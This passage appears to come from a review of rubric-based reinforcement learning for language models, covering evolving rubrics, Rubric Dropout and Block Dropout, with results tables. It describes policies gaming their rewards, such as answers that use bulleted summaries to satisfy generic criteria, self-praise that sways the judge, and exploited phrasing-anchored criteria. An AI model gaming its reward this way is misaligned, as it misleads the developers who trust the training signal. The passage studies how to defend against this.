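Revising the rubrics with four pairs from a single strong model raised their accuracy on pairs of strong answers from 40.3 to 49.2 percent, with ties counted as errors. The rubrics based on 16 models were slightly less accurate, at 47.9 percent, but produced the best policy, so accuracy on these pairs can't explain the whole gain.

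Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, so that disagreement between two models would not affect the comparison. The method therefore assumes that GPT-4.1 can tell which of two strong answers is better, and the win rates cannot test that assumption. The HealthBench scores are more independent because physicians wrote the criteria.

### Criteria from the policy's current answers

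Repairs made before training can't address habits that the policy develops later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria at every training step, whereas *MetaRubric* revises its rubrics between stages. For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, merges duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the original list. The judge then grades that step's answers with the longer rubric.

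One example from Rezaei and colleagues asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The original rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds an irrelevant remark about solubility, while the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. They consider the second remark useful and missing from the rubric, but sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that remark would reward a false claim. The method depends on o3-mini to recognize which differences are improvements, and on the judge to grade the new criteria reliably.

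Some new criteria are also hard to grade. For a question about chemical synthesis, one criterion requires a plausible mechanism, a clear justification for each step and a distinction between established and speculative reactions. It combines three requirements and is partly subjective, and both flaws make verdicts unreliable.

The method still improved Qwen2.5-7B on most tests. The two versions in the table differ in which earlier policy supplied the comparison answers.

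| Training reward | AlpacaEval wins | Corrected for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| New criteria, compared with the initial model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
| New criteria, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

Correcting for length removes most of the apparent gain on AlpacaEval. The remaining improvement is more convincing because the score on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, also rose slightly. A version that based new criteria on single answers from the initial model scored only 33.6 percent on GPQA-Diamond, so comparing two answers seems to help.

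*DR Tulu* (2025) also uses evolving rubrics, in training a research assistant that searches the web and must support its claims with retrieved evidence.

### A reference score that peaks and falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop a policy from relying on any one criterion, rather than try to write better criteria. They first trained Qwen3-8B without this defense on RubricHub's medical prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the policy answered the 1,000 questions in HealthBench-Hard. Both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the answers.

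Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In science, which was tested with ResearchQA, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46 percent at step 600.

A reference judge that was stricter by a constant amount would give lower scores throughout, but that alone would not make its scores fall while the training score rose. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge whose errors change with the policy's style could produce this pattern.

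They attribute the decline to the fixed rubric. Many of RubricHub's criteria are generic and recur across prompts, such as requiring a well-organized answer. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary might satisfy this criterion on every prompt, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

### One subset for all answers to a prompt

Rubric Dropout removes a random share of the criteria from each rubric at every step, always keeping at least three, and calculates the weighted sum from the remaining criteria. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

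All answers to a prompt must be graded on the same subset of criteria because GRPO compares them. Suppose the policy twice samples the thorough answer with the wrong dose. If the first copy's subset contains the drug class, the side effects and the advice to see a doctor, it earns 6/6. If the second copy's subset contains the dose, the drug class and the layout, it earns 3/8. GRPO would then favor the first copy, although the two are identical.

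If dropout removes two of the five criteria in the dose example, six of the ten possible subsets include the dose. The table gives each answer's average advantage when the answers share a subset.

| Criteria in the reward | Thorough, wrong dose | Terse, correct dose | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | +1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Three, including the dose | +0.05 | +1.15 | −1.20 |
| Three, without the dose | +1.25 | −1.15 | −0.10 |
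| Average over all ten subsets | +0.53 | +0.23 | −0.76 |

Any two of the easier criteria are worth at most 4 points together, and the dose is worth 5, so the correct answer scores higher whenever the subset includes the dose. On average, dropout gives the correct answer a positive advantage, but the wrong answer's advantage is still larger.

This improvement depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that before that step, dropout on average only shrinks the differences between answers, without changing their order. It also adds noise, most of all for answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this noise slows the learning of shortcuts, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

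In the dose example, the noise affects the correct answer most, because all of its reward comes from one criterion, the dose. That answer's average advantage is +1.15 when the subset includes the dose and −1.15 when it doesn't. The paper mentions an untested variant that never drops certain criteria. Always keeping the dose would be much better, because every step would then give the advantages in the table's second row.

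### Dropping near-duplicates together

Removing one criterion has little effect if another covers almost the same content. One RubricHub question is about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria concern how rare the injury becomes after age five. If dropout removes eight criteria at random on each step, at least one of those three remains on 90 percent of steps, and the policy can still earn points for the same content.

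Block Dropout sorts criteria with similar wording into blocks before training, then keeps or drops each block as a whole. At a dropout rate of 50 percent, the three criteria would disappear together on roughly half of the steps. An answer can earn credit without meeting every criterion in a block, whereas ProRubric requires it to meet every criterion in a group.

Another block in the same rubric contains four criteria about the anatomy behind the injury. One is a phrasing-anchored criterion that requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires an explanation of why older children are less at risk. When Block Dropout removes the block, the policy loses the reward for both the phrase and the explanation, but the phrase still earns credit whenever the block is active. A repair like RubricArmor's might correct the phrasing-anchored criterion, if the attacker found an answer that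 exploited it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues compared Block Dropout with ordinary dropout in medicine and science at three model sizes. Block Dropout's reported reference scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher in all six comparisons. The largest gain, for the 4B model in medicine, is doubtful. The researchers trained that model twice with each method but compared only the later runs, in which Block Dropout scored 25.9 and ordinary dropout 23.1. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout scored higher, with 26.2 against 25.1.

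### A slower decline

The table shows the 8B model's reference scores with ordinary dropout. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline in the reference score. With half of the criteria dropped, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak and ended near 53 percent, compared with a fall of 21.5 points without dropout. Dropout also raised the peak by about two points in science but barely changed it in medicine.

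Stopping the undefended science run at its peak would give a better policy than training with dropout until step 600. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes the self-internalization gap, which is one possible stopping signal that a developer could use alongside dropout.

The late gain in medicine is small compared with the differences between repeated runs. The 4B model scored 23.2 without dropout, and 26.2 and 23.1 in two runs with half of the criteria dropped, so the second run showed no gain. Nearly all the other results come from single runs. The science gain at 8B is more convincing because it is larger and dropout also raised the late science scores at 4B and 1.7B.

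The detailed 8B results suggest that dropout preserved more than superficial features. At step 600, the reference judge passed 44.0 percent of the medical criteria for context awareness when half of the criteria were dropped during training, compared with 31.3 percent without dropout. In science, the largest gains were for criteria on comparisons, limitations and impact.

Higher dropout rates did not always help. At 60 percent, the late medical score was 27.7, slightly below the undefended run, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover all aspects of a good answer. Giving more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differed produced an even lower score, 27.0.

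Dropout doesn't make the judge more accurate. If self-praise makes a judge more lenient on every criterion, a response that praises itself will earn extra credit whichever criteria remain. With half of the criteria dropped, GPT-4o-mini gave a pass where the reference judge did not on 37.2 percent of the medical criteria, compared with 40.4 percent without dropout. Dropout should work better against habits that earn extra credit on only a few criteria.

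### How the repairs fared in longer training

RubricArmor has not been tested over a comparably long run. Its training made three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128, or about 47 updates. The undefended medical run in *Rubric Dropout*, which used the same learning rate, did not peak until around step 240. Yang, Zhang and colleagues report scores for the trained policies but no reference score during training, so the results don't show whether a repaired rubric delays the decline.

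Some failures do appear this early, such as most of the loss of appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But the RubricArmor tests have no separate measure of that kind.

Seven rounds of attack are also a weaker test than hundreds of training steps, because the attacker has to think of a flaw in the rubric, while a policy can find one by chance and then exploit it on thousands of prompts. A stronger test would be to train a policy on the repaired rubrics for several hundred steps and have people or an independent model check its highest-scoring answers for serious flaws.

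Zhang and colleagues ran longer training with their revised rubrics in medicine and finance. With the initial rubrics, or rubrics revised with a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell rapidly. With rubrics revised with several diverse pairs, the scores stayed high for much longer, but over-optimization still appeared late in training.

Rezaei and colleagues trained for three passes through their data and tested the policies ten times per pass on fixed, human-written rubrics. Policies trained with new criteria kept scoring higher than those trained without them, but GPT-4.1-mini gave these scores and was also the training judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the answers without a rubric and also favored the policies trained with new criteria. The paper does not report a stronger judge's scores on the same rubrics, so it can't show how much of the rubric gain came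 from the training judge's mistakes.

Yang, Guo and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data. The policies trained with dropout kept higher reference scores in both fields, so the benefit lasted beyond the first 600 steps. However, the medical reference score still measures how well answers meet HealthBench's criteria, as judged by a stronger model. None of these experiments used the consensus criteria that showed the loss of appropriateness in the medical study.
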